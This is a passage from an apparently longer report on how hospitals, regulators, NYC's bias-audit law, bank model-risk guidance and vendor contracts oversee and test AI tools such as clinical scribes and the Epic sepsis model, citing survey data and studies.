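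Delay is the most practical objection to extending IRB review, and it has a precedent in Michigan. More than 100 intensive care units there used a simple checklist for inserting catheters, and bloodstream infections fell by as much as two thirds. In 2007 federal regulators decided that the project was research and lacked proper IRB review. Data collection stopped until the regulators relented early the next year. A hospital with hundreds of AI tools, many of them updated every few months, could face such a delay every week if each update needed prior approval.

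Supporters can reply that most reviews don't have to be slow. Under the expedited procedure, a single experienced reviewer can approve a low-risk study, though only the full board can reject one. The University of Washington expects most discovery and translation studies to qualify. For updates, the MRCT Center suggests agreeing in advance which changes in performance or risk would require the board to review a model again. The scribe could then receive a corrected spelling list immediately, but a new language model would need testing first. This answers much of the objection, but somebody would have to measure performance after every update, which may take longer than the board meeting.

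An IRB needs only five members, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. Few boards will have someone who can judge whether a validation study is sound. They can invite outside specialists, who may not vote, and the University of Washington generally consults AI experts for translation and deployment studies. Expertise doesn't help much if a vendor keeps its training data secret, and the MRCT Center acknowledges that full information may not be available. The board can then refuse the study, as the IT director in one of the seven cities refused to buy a product without performance data.

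The objection about mandate is the hardest to answer. The Common Rule gives an IRB no authority outside research, and even within research its long-range clause excludes some of the harms that worry critics most. Nothing in the rule forbids a hospital from requiring its IRB to approve every clinical AI tool, but the board's power over the scribe would then come from the hospital's management. Federal law stops hospital officials from overriding an IRB's rejection of a study, but not from switching on a scribe that the board had rejected under hospital policy.

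## What compliance offices notice

Unlike an IRB, a compliance office can examine anything the hospital does that a law regulates, including its use of software bought years ago. The laws also limit what the office can find, because it looks for breaches of written duties.

Compliance staff start from a legal duty and choose a control, a step that should lead people to meet it. They then collect evidence that people took the step, and report any gaps. Some US states, for instance, require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. A hospital in one of those states might have receptionists ask each patient about the AI scribe and tick a box in the record. The compliance office can check 100 recorded visits for the ticks. If 12 are missing, it has found a problem that a security scan would not reveal, and it knows which clinics to call.

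| What went wrong | Legal duty | Usual control | Evidence the office collects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scribe recorded a patient who never agreed | State law on recording | Staff ask and tick a box | Ticks in a sample of visits |
| The vendor passed recordings to another company without a privacy agreement | Federal health privacy rules | A signed agreement before any transfer | The agreements and a list of subcontractors |
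| The clinic billed for a service nobody provided | Federal billing law | Staff check that the note supports the bill | Notes compared with bills |
| The note describes a chest examination that never happened | A general duty to keep accurate records | The doctor signs the note | The signature |

Anyone who checks the files can see that the consent and the privacy agreement are missing. They can't see that the chest examination is false, because the control was the doctor's signature and the doctor signed. A billing check may not catch it either, because the auditor compares the bill with the note, and an invented examination can only make the bill look better supported.

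None of these duties sets a maximum rate of false findings. Lawmakers could set one, and New York City has tried something similar with hiring software.

### A law that requires a measurement

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. It covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that scores or sorts people who apply for a job or a promotion. Bias in these tools, such as a tendency to pass over qualified women, is a behavioral risk. An employer may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the tool.

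New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its public page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists the missed steps people can report: the employer did not have the audit done, did not post the summary or did not give notice. The list does not include bias itself, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

The audit consists mostly of simple arithmetic, which Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*. If a tool advances applicants, the auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that it selects. If it gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the rate of the most successful group:

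impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate

Suppose a hiring tool advances 100 of 200 male applicants (50%) and 90 of 200 female applicants (45%). The impact ratio for women is 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. Federal agencies treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 has no such threshold, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.4 complies with that law if it publishes the ratio on time.

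The auditor has a lot of freedom in producing that number. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

Gerchick and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, from 44 published reports. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, which can change the impact ratio substantially. If 100 more women had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 90 ÷ 300, or 30%, and the impact ratio would drop to 0.6. If the tool had advanced all 100, the ratio would be about 1.27. Where the audits gave enough information to calculate such limits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge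 that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.

Some audits had little to do with the tool's real use. The law allows test data when an employer has too few real applicants, and at least one auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others appeared to share results from the same analyses. Pooling gives the auditor more data, but an employer can then rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. A hospital that accepted a scribe's error rate from other hospitals would have the same problem.

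### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same résumé scoring software, but only one would need to have it audited. For example, the law applies if a company gives the score 40% of the weight and splits the rest equally between an interview and experience, but not if it weights all three equally.

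In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what a job seeker could find out. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers about anything missed. In total, they found 18 employers that had posted an audit and 13 that had posted a notice. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

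Students found no posted audit for about 95% of employers, but the study can't show how many of those employers were breaking the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may have hidden the audit so well that a student couldn't find it in half an hour. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't. The sample also came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the study provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants.

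The posted results may be unusually favorable too. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in that study were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Keeping a bad result private may be cheaper, because the fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a posted ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much larger discrimination case. Employers did post some unfavorable results, however. In a later, larger collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits included at least one ratio below 0.8.

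### Same audits, different findings

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller (not the city comptroller, whose auditors examined MyCity) called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 ineffective. DCWP had reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The issues included the quality of the bias audit, the auditor's independence and whether the results were properly public.

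The 17 are only potential violations, and DCWP declined to investigate all of them fully. But the gap between one and 17 is hard to attribute to the law's vagueness alone, since both offices applied the same law to the same companies. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, the IT office that ran the MyCity chatbot. In this case, DCWP would probably have done better to involve that office.

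The review would also have missed any employer that ignored the law entirely, because of how DCWP chose the companies. Timko and Schmidt note in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that DCWP took the 32 from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had listed employers with posted audits.

The city relied on complaints about those employers, and very few came in. Job seekers rarely know that software has scored their applications, let alone whether the law covers it. Anyone who did complain by telephone may not have reached DCWP, since 75% of state auditors' test calls to the city's 311 line never did. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer.

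DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The first point is weak, like VA's empty search for AI incidents, because so few complaints could have reached DCWP. DCWP accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Whether it has the power to go looking is itself in dispute. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no proactive investigatory powers, while Timko and Schmidt report the state auditors as finding that it allows proactive enforcement. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these bias audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.)

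Enforcement may be changing at New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has more money and staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive investigations and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use.

### Banks and the duty to argue with a model

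Large US banks have had something closer to a real test of behavior. A bank might use a model to estimate how likely borrowers are to default, and if the estimates are too low, it will lend too much. In 2011 federal regulators issued guidance on managing this "model risk". On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

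The central idea is "effective challenge", in which experts examine a model critically and get it changed where necessary. They need to understand the model, be independent enough of its builders and users to be objective, and have enough standing in the bank for people to act on their findings. Ontario's clinical evaluators plausibly had the expertise and independence when they read the AI scribes' notes, but not the standing.

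Banks call this testing validation, and they generally do it before first using a model. The validators examine the model's design and assumptions, then compare its outputs with actual outcomes. If a model predicted that 2% of a group of loans would default and 5% did, they would ask whether to adjust the model or rebuild it. Monitoring continues for as long as the bank uses the model. If staff start using it for a new purpose, the regulators advise further analysis of that use. VA did no comparable analysis when clinicians began drafting notes with office chat tools.

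The same principles apply to models from vendors. The regulators accept that a vendor may withhold its code and data, but they still expect the bank to learn how the product was designed and how it performs, and to check its results against real outcomes. Several of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied did not investigate further after the vendor refused to share information.

None of this is a legal requirement to test, though. The 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance contains no data on whether banks that follow it make fewer costly mistakes.

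The guidance also addresses a narrow range of harm, because it defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. A lending model that wrongly rejects a few hundred reliable borrowers might cost a bank very little, while some of those borrowers lose the chance to buy a house. Fair-lending law, which is separate from the guidance, covers part of that problem.

Most importantly for the AI scribe, the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. The regulators say they excluded both because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", which could equally be a reason to test them more. Banks are supposed to choose suitable controls through their general risk management. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, said the agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and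 AI agents.

A hospital that adopted the bank guidance exactly as written would therefore validate its sepsis model but not its scribe. It could instead use the same method for both. To validate the scribe, it could compare 400 notes with 400 recordings, much as a bank compares predicted defaults with real ones, and give the reviewers the authority to suspend the scribe.

The bank regulators also caution that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review, not on where it sits in the organization chart. This is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask companies which department leads AI governance. If 40% answered "legal and compliance", some of those departments might have statisticians who test models, while others might have one lawyer who keeps a list of policies.

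### Procedures as symbols

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known theory of why legal duties can produce a lot of activity and little change. Her book *Working Law* (2016) is about US civil rights law. Nearly every American company has had an anti-discrimination policy for decades, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior jobs. As CASBS's *Working law* summarizes it, Edelman's explanation starts with a vague law that forbids discrimination without specifying what an employer must do, so managers have a large say in what it means in practice. They set up diversity programs and grievance procedures, and courts come to treat having these programs as a sign that the employer obeys the law. Hetzler's review of the book quotes Edelman calling such programs "little more than cosmetic compliance."

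According to another review of *Working Law*, judges define compliance only in response to the defenses that employers' lawyers present. A procedure that lawyers cite often enough can become the standard, so employers in effect help write the rule that courts later apply to them.

Much of this applies to Local Law 144. Its definition of a covered tool is vague, employers interpret it for themselves, and the resulting document can appear to show that a tool has no problems. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the published version did not report how many applicants were in each group. Another audit, based only on test data, displayed all its results in green.

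Edelman argues that employers display their procedures because doing so protects them in court. Bias audits fit this account poorly in one respect, because at least some employers seem to have paid for audits and then hidden them, fearing how a court would interpret the numbers. A plaintiff can use an impact ratio of 0.6 but nothing in a diversity policy. So a duty to publish a measurement is harder to turn into an empty symbol than a duty to have a policy, though it also gives employers a stronger motive to avoid the duty altogether.

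Defenders of compliance can reply that even a formal duty changes what people inside an organization can do. An employee who thinks a tool is unfair can ask for money to test it because the law requires a test, and the test leaves a record. If the law forbids using an untested tool, the compliance officer has grounds to insist that colleagues switch it off. Similarly, under other rules in this field, a federal agency must stop a high-impact AI use that doesn't comply, and a US research board can refuse a study. Stryker (2019) partly supports this reply in *Political Economy and Working Law*, arguing that managers' reshaping of legal duties doesn't always harm the law's aims. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) leaves the question of what conditions might make symbolic structures effective to future research.

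New York's experience offers a little evidence for the reply. All 116 audits are public because of the law, and without them the researchers and state auditors would have had nothing to criticize. The best evidence about power comes from one employer that answered Wright and colleagues' survey. It used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, to comply with the law. The law affected that employer's conduct, but whether it made hiring there any fairer is unknown, because people now make those decisions without the software and no law requires the employer to publish impact ratios for its human recruiters.

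## Hospital AI committees and shared responsibility

Compliance officers, safety staff and clinicians notice different failures, so many hospitals have put them on a committee together or divided responsibility for AI among several offices. The best national evidence on how hospitals assign this work comes from an annual survey of hospital information technology by the American Hospital Association (AHA), the main US hospital trade group. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the answers for the federal health department. It covers predictive models, which are software that gives a patient or case a risk score or class. A typical model estimates who will develop sepsis or miss an appointment.

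### Who is accountable for evaluating models

The 2024 survey was the first to include a question about who was accountable for evaluating these models. Hospitals could select any of five options that applied, and 74% of the hospitals that used predictive models selected more than one.

| Accountable for evaluating predictive models | Share of hospitals |
|---|---|
| A committee or task force for predictive models | 66% |
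| Department or division leaders | 60% |
| Clinical decision support committee (which typically manages alerts in the health record) or a similar committee | 56% |
| A senior technology executive | 55% |
| IT staff | 41% |
| None of these | 3% |

Judging by these answers, most hospitals do not leave AI to the IT department alone. Hospitals named IT staff least often, and they named almost three bodies on average. Since 66% named an AI committee and 3% named nobody, at most 31% can have relied only on IT staff and a technology executive. The share is probably lower, because some hospitals without an AI committee will have named department leaders or the decision support committee.

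The 41% figure understates the IT department's role because the "senior executive" option includes chief information officers and directors of technology. The form also had no option for compliance, patient safety, the IRB or purchasing, so a hospital whose patient safety office tested every model would have had to choose a different one.

The answers also depend on who gave them. The AHA wrote to each hospital's chief executive and asked for answers from the person who knew most about health IT. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* also notes that this is typically the chief information officer. That person may not have heard about a test in the cardiology department, or may have described a committee's duties as written rather than what it does. About half of hospitals responded. The survey had no question about whether the accountable body could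 switch a model off, and a committee that meets twice a year to read vendors' summaries counts the same as one that tests every model.

### How many models hospitals test

Most hospitals that used predictive models said they had evaluated at least a few of them on data from their own hospital or health system, but fewer said they had evaluated most or all of them.

| Type of evaluation, 2024 | At least a few models | All or most models | Don't know |
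|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Monitoring after deployment | 79% | 58% | 18% |

A hospital that has tested three of its 20 models appears only in the left column, and its sepsis model could be among the 17 untested ones.

Most hospitals that didn't report testing their models answered "don't know." Only about 3% said they had done no testing for accuracy, and about 5% said the same for bias. At one hospital in five, the person who supposedly knew most about its IT couldn't say whether anyone had checked the models for bias. Another department may have checked, but a hospital where three bodies are accountable and none of them keeps a list would give the same answer.

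News reports in early 2025 gave lower figures. Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues analyzed 2023 survey data from 2,425 hospitals for the journal Health Affairs. They reported that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. Chang and colleagues give 80% and 73% for the same 2023 survey.

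The two teams shared a member, Jordan Everson, and their figures almost certainly differ only because they counted differently. The 80% and 73% include hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models. If Chang and colleagues count only hospitals that tested all or most of their models, their 2023 figures fall to 63% and 44%, very close to Nong's. Nong's team also describes hospitals that "systematically evaluated" their models, in a passage quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025).

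The health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2025) said that just 44% of hospitals using AI tested it for bias, but that figure counts only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. About half of the other 56% had tested some or a few. From 2023 to 2024, the share testing all or most models for bias rose by 13 points, while the share testing any barely changed, so the gain seems to have come mainly from hospitals that were already doing some testing.

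### Generative AI in the newer surveys

None of these figures covers AI scribes. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. They found that 77% used generative AI, 69% used predictive models, and 73% used generative AI to draft notes from recorded visits. Use of generative AI built into the health record nearly doubled in a year, from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. They report that adoption more than doubled, but that compares the 32% with a 2025 figure that also counts generative AI outside the health record.

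Their article covers adoption, not who checks the tools. One hospital in eight used generative AI but no predictive models, so questions about evaluating predictive models would not show how those hospitals oversee their AI. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) did include a question about the share of generative tools for which hospitals had information on development and testing. The 2026 questionnaire (American Hospital Association, 2026) has a separate question on evaluating generative AI and adds AI agents to the list of tools.

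Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) provide some indirect evidence in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. They compared how hospitals tested predictive models in 2024 with how soon those hospitals adopted generative AI. Hospitals got credit for testing accuracy, bias and performance after deployment if they ran the test in question on most or all of their models.

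| Tests applied to most or all predictive models | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% |
| One | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 40% | 40% |

Most hospitals that did no testing were slow to adopt generative AI, probably because they had few technical staff to test or deploy it. Among hospitals that did test, the most thorough were more likely to wait. Everson and colleagues conclude that a hospital's record vendor and finances may have driven adoption more than its ability to check the results. Among hospitals using Epic's record system, 49% already had generative AI, compared with 16% of those using Oracle's.

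Small rural hospitals are a particular concern. After adjusting for differences such as system membership, Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, a federal category for small and remote hospitals, were about as likely as others to use generative AI in 2025. Yet only 47% had tested all or most of their predictive models for bias in 2024, compared with 60% of other hospitals. AI scribes also take more labor to test than predictive models. A data analyst can compare 5,000 sepsis scores with patient outcomes using one database query, but a person has to read the notes a scribe writes to check them.

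### What hospital leaders say in interviews

Before the AHA data existed, Nong interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centers, which are among the best-equipped hospitals in the country. Their processes ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every tool involving machine learning to one person deciding what to use. Nong told Tradeoffs that only four of the 13 described considering equity in their process.

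*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) recounts how interviews at academic centers, apparently the same ones, led to governance being classified as well-defined, emerging or interpersonal. Resources shaped which type a center had. "Interpersonal" presumably describes centers where the outcome depends on whom a doctor knows on the data team. Such a system can work well for years but break down when that person leaves.

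Much less is known about community hospitals. In early 2025 Nong was about to interview leaders of safety net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients. Nong and others have also brought together health system leaders from across Minnesota to discuss governance and resources, a project described in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference*. North Country Hospital, a critical access hospital in Newport, Vermont, created an AI committee to make adoption safer and more transparent, according to its own account in a vendor-sponsored article for hospital trustees (Batchelder and Dale, 2026). So a very small hospital can form a committee, but that doesn't mean it can afford to test anything.

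Executives of large health systems gave more detail on a panel in July 2026, reported in the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps*. CommonSpirit Health, with 150 hospitals, has a 25-member committee that has rejected 17 proposed uses of AI. CommonSpirit also dropped an AI scribe vendor during contract talks because of how the vendor used patient data. This is more authority than Ontario's clinical evaluators had over the scribes they scored. But the problem with the vendor could have been found in an ordinary privacy review, and the executives did not give the reasons for the 17 rejections, so it is hard to tell how often the committee stops a tool because of what it writes or predicts.

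Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, chose not to create a separate AI committee and instead wrote responsibility for AI into the charter of every existing board committee. Its chief executive, Rob Allen, described a recent deployment in which a nurse's note mentioned housekeeping turning over a room, and a summarization tool reported that the care team had "cleaned the patient." Someone evidently noticed the error, but Allen didn't say who or how.

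Published advice overwhelmingly favors committees. Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, reviewed 19 governance frameworks, all of which stressed the role of multidisciplinary bodies. But only six came from primary studies, and most scored poorly on how openly their developers explained their methods. The agreement is mostly expert opinion, which may well be right but isn't evidence that committees reduce errors. Hussein and colleagues add that existing frameworks tend to suit large academic systems that employ data scientists.

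### The Epic sepsis model

In the late 2010s, hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis. The model was part of the health record software they already had, so a hospital could switch it on without choosing a new vendor or inviting bids. City offices now get AI features in the same way. Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, but independent researchers had published very little about how well it worked elsewhere.

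Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) filled that gap in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's medical center, between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%. The researchers compared the model's scores from before the onset of sepsis with patients' outcomes.

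They summarized the result as an area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but the value at Michigan was 0.63.

If the hospital had sent an alert whenever a score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It would have missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). Only 843 of the flagged stays, about one in eight, involved sepsis, and in most of those, doctors had already started antibiotics in good time. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or one useful alert for every 38 flagged stays.

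Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a fair criticism of the study, but if the model needed local tuning to work, each hospital needed someone who could do it. A hospital that had simply switched the model on as a feature of its record system might not have known this.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised its sepsis model, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and was recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it. The Michigan figures therefore describe an older version. In 2024 the health department issued a rule that required makers of certified health records to give users information for evaluating AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study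 says*. In its 2026 questionnaire, the AHA asks hospitals whether they have a sepsis algorithm in routine use.

Michigan Medicine had researchers who could do this study, and most hospitals don't. But even a small hospital could calculate roughly how often the model catches sepsis. If the hospital had 40 sepsis cases in a year and the model caught 13, it could estimate that the model catches between about 20% and 48% of cases, so the model probably misses more than half. Checking for racial bias would be harder. If eight of the 40 patients were Black, even a well-designed committee couldn't learn much about how the model performs for Black patients from that hospital's data alone.

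### The committee or the money

Hospitals that test more might have the right body in charge, or they might have more money and staff. Chang and colleagues report evaluation rates by type of hospital but not by accountable body, so their figures can't show whether hospitals with an AI committee test more than hospitals without one. The figures by hospital type below appear to count hospitals that tested all or most of their models, since they are consistent with the overall rates of 71%, 57% and 58%.

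| Type of hospital, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| More than 400 beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| Uses the leading record vendor | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another vendor | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |

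Rates of accuracy testing differ by 35 percentage points between system and independent hospitals, but by only nine between large and small ones. This suggests that shared staff matter more than hospital size. A 60-bed hospital in a large system can rely on analysts at headquarters, unlike an independent hospital of the same size. The gap between system and independent hospitals also grew between 2023 and 2024, as accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% in system hospitals and slipped from 44% to 41% in independent ones.

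Part of the gap may come from the wording of the question. Because it covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system," a hospital in a chain could truthfully say yes even if the test included none of its own patients. The high figures for for-profit hospitals call for particular caution, because a few large chains could account for many of the 222 hospitals in that group, and one head office may have given the same answer for dozens of them.

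Other evidence also suggests that hospitals with more resources do more to oversee AI. Nong's team found more testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that built their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. People who can build a model generally know how to test one. A commercial survey of 182 hospital leaders, reported by the Advisory Board (2025), found that large systems planned to spend a median of 6.8% of their IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance, compared with 2.3% at small hospitals. The survey is small and comes from a market research firm, but the difference between large and small hospitals is unsurprising.

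The committee itself may still have an effect, but a simple comparison of hospitals with and without one would be misleading. In an invented example, 80% of 800 system hospitals have an AI committee, as do 30% of 200 independent hospitals. Suppose 75% of the system hospitals and 40% of the independent ones test their models, and the committee makes no difference in either group. Then 72% of all hospitals with a committee test their models, against 59% of those without, and the 13-point gap arises only because system hospitals are more likely both to have a committee and to test.

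The AHA sells its data, so researchers could make a better comparison by matching hospitals on vendor, margins and type of ownership. Because all the answers come from a single point in time, that comparison still wouldn't show whether the committee or the testing came first. A committee might lead a hospital to start testing, or a hospital that already tests might set up a committee to deal with the results. If the AHA repeats its question about accountability, researchers could follow the hospitals that create a committee between two surveys and see whether their testing changes. The surveys so far show how common testing is and which hospitals do it, but not what would happen if a hospital changed the body in charge, and they have no data on whether testing prevented harm. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, describes a similar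 limit in the wider literature. Shortages of staff and money are common to most of the problems it identifies, but the studies don't establish that the shortages cause them.

*Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* describes a project that comes closer to an experiment. The Health AI Partnership is lending outside expertise to four community health centers and one community hospital. Two of the five sites chose an AI scribe. An independent evaluation is under way. If testing improves at these sites while the same offices stay in charge, that would favor the resources explanation, though five volunteer sites are a very small sample.

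### Whether more reviewers catch more

Several bodies are accountable at three quarters of hospitals, so it matters whether each does its own checks or relies on the others. Chang and colleagues compare this arrangement to the three lines of defense in finance, where the staff who use a model check it, a separate risk team checks it again, and internal auditors check whether both groups did their jobs. The comparison is somewhat generous to hospitals, because the survey records only that a hospital selected four groups. Those groups might do four different checks, or they might all attend the same vendor presentation.

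If three reviewers each catch half of the serious errors and work independently, one error in eight gets past all three (0.5³ = 0.125). If they all rely on the same vendor report, they will tend to miss the same errors, and up to half could get through. If each reviewer relaxes because two others are looking, and so catches only a fifth, about 51% get through even when they work independently (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), roughly the same as with a single reviewer who catches half.

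Nobody seems to have measured which of these best describes hospitals. The lack of coordination between the VA's AI teams and its patient safety center is one sign of the complacent version. Health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026) thought responsibility remained when AI entered their work but became harder to locate, because it was spread across clinicians, hospitals, developers and regulators. Their views concerned blame after an injury rather than who checks a tool beforehand, but the two are related, because people who don't expect to answer for an error have less reason to look for it.

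How a hospital divides the work among its AI committees probably matters more than how many it has. According to HealthLeaders, Providence, a large health system, has an AI guardrails workgroup under its chief data officer, an information protection committee under its chief information security officer, and a data ethics council under its chief ethicist. Each has a sensible subject, but it isn't clear from this list which of them would count the notes that describe a chest examination nobody performed. Providence may well have settled that internally, but a hospital that hasn't could have three active committees without measuring how often such errors occur.

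*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (2022) describes a health system whose AI committee works with the IRB so that every AI application goes through either the committee's clinical review or research oversight. This keeps routine rollouts from going unreviewed. A committee can apply the same idea internally by making one person responsible for each check and asking that person to report a number. Other members can still look, but their attention adds to that person's work instead of replacing it.

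### Where premise 4 fails and where it survives

Premise 4, that no other body catches what procurement and IT reviews leave out, is false as a general statement about US hospitals. Most hospitals with predictive models name somebody outside IT as accountable, and most report testing at least some of the models. The Association of Health Care Journalists also describes a problem that clinicians caught at the University of California, San Francisco. A scheduling tool from their record vendor used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict who would miss an appointment, then double-booked those patients' slots. If everyone turned up, each patient got less time with a clinician. The health system offered flexible appointment times, telehealth visits and help with transportation instead.

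The premise is more accurate for some hospitals and tools than for others. Most independent hospitals with predictive models did not report testing all or most of them for accuracy, and more than two thirds did not report testing all or most of them for bias. Hospitals test billing and outpatient models less than inpatient ones. Nong worries more about harm from billing and scheduling tools than about clinical errors, because quality staff, lawyers and regulators already watch clinical care. There is no comparable national figure on testing for scribes, the most common generative tool in hospitals. An independent hospital that started using a scribe last year may be quite close to what premise 4 describes if its committee has met twice and it has nobody to read the notes, even though its chief information officer could truthfully tick three boxes on the survey.

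## Using purchase contracts to test and control model behavior

A purchase contract gives a hospital some control over its AI scribe, even if the hospital can't staff an AI committee. Before signing, the hospital can refuse to pay until it has seen the scribe produce accurate notes, because the vendor wants the sale and no clinic depends on the product yet. A year later, doctors rely on the scribe throughout the day, and dropping it has become expensive.

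A contract can also cover what regulators don't. The laws that compliance offices enforce set no maximum rate of invented findings, but a hospital can write one into its agreement with a vendor. If the vendor exceeds that rate, the hospital can withhold payment without waiting for an agency to act on a complaint.

Some buyers do use this power. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines 13 federal AI purchases. In one, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) dropped software that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. In another, the Army turned down licensing proposals of around $300,000 per combat vehicle per year. The managers of Maven, which uses AI to find possible military targets in images, gave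 several vendors small contracts to test their products before committing to larger ones.

### Six terms for a scribe contract

The table outlines what a hospital might ask of a scribe vendor. The numbers are invented, and a lawyer would need to add a lot.

| Term | What the contract would say |
|---|---|
| Fact sheet | The vendor names the speech and language models it uses, the data it tested them on, its rates of invented findings, wrong drugs and omissions, and the failures it knows about. A false answer is a breach of contract. |
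| Acceptance test | The hospital runs 300 recorded visits that the vendor has never heard through the scribe. Clinicians compare the notes with the recordings. At most three notes may contain a serious invented finding, with separate limits for wrong drugs and omissions. The hospital pays nothing until the scribe passes. |
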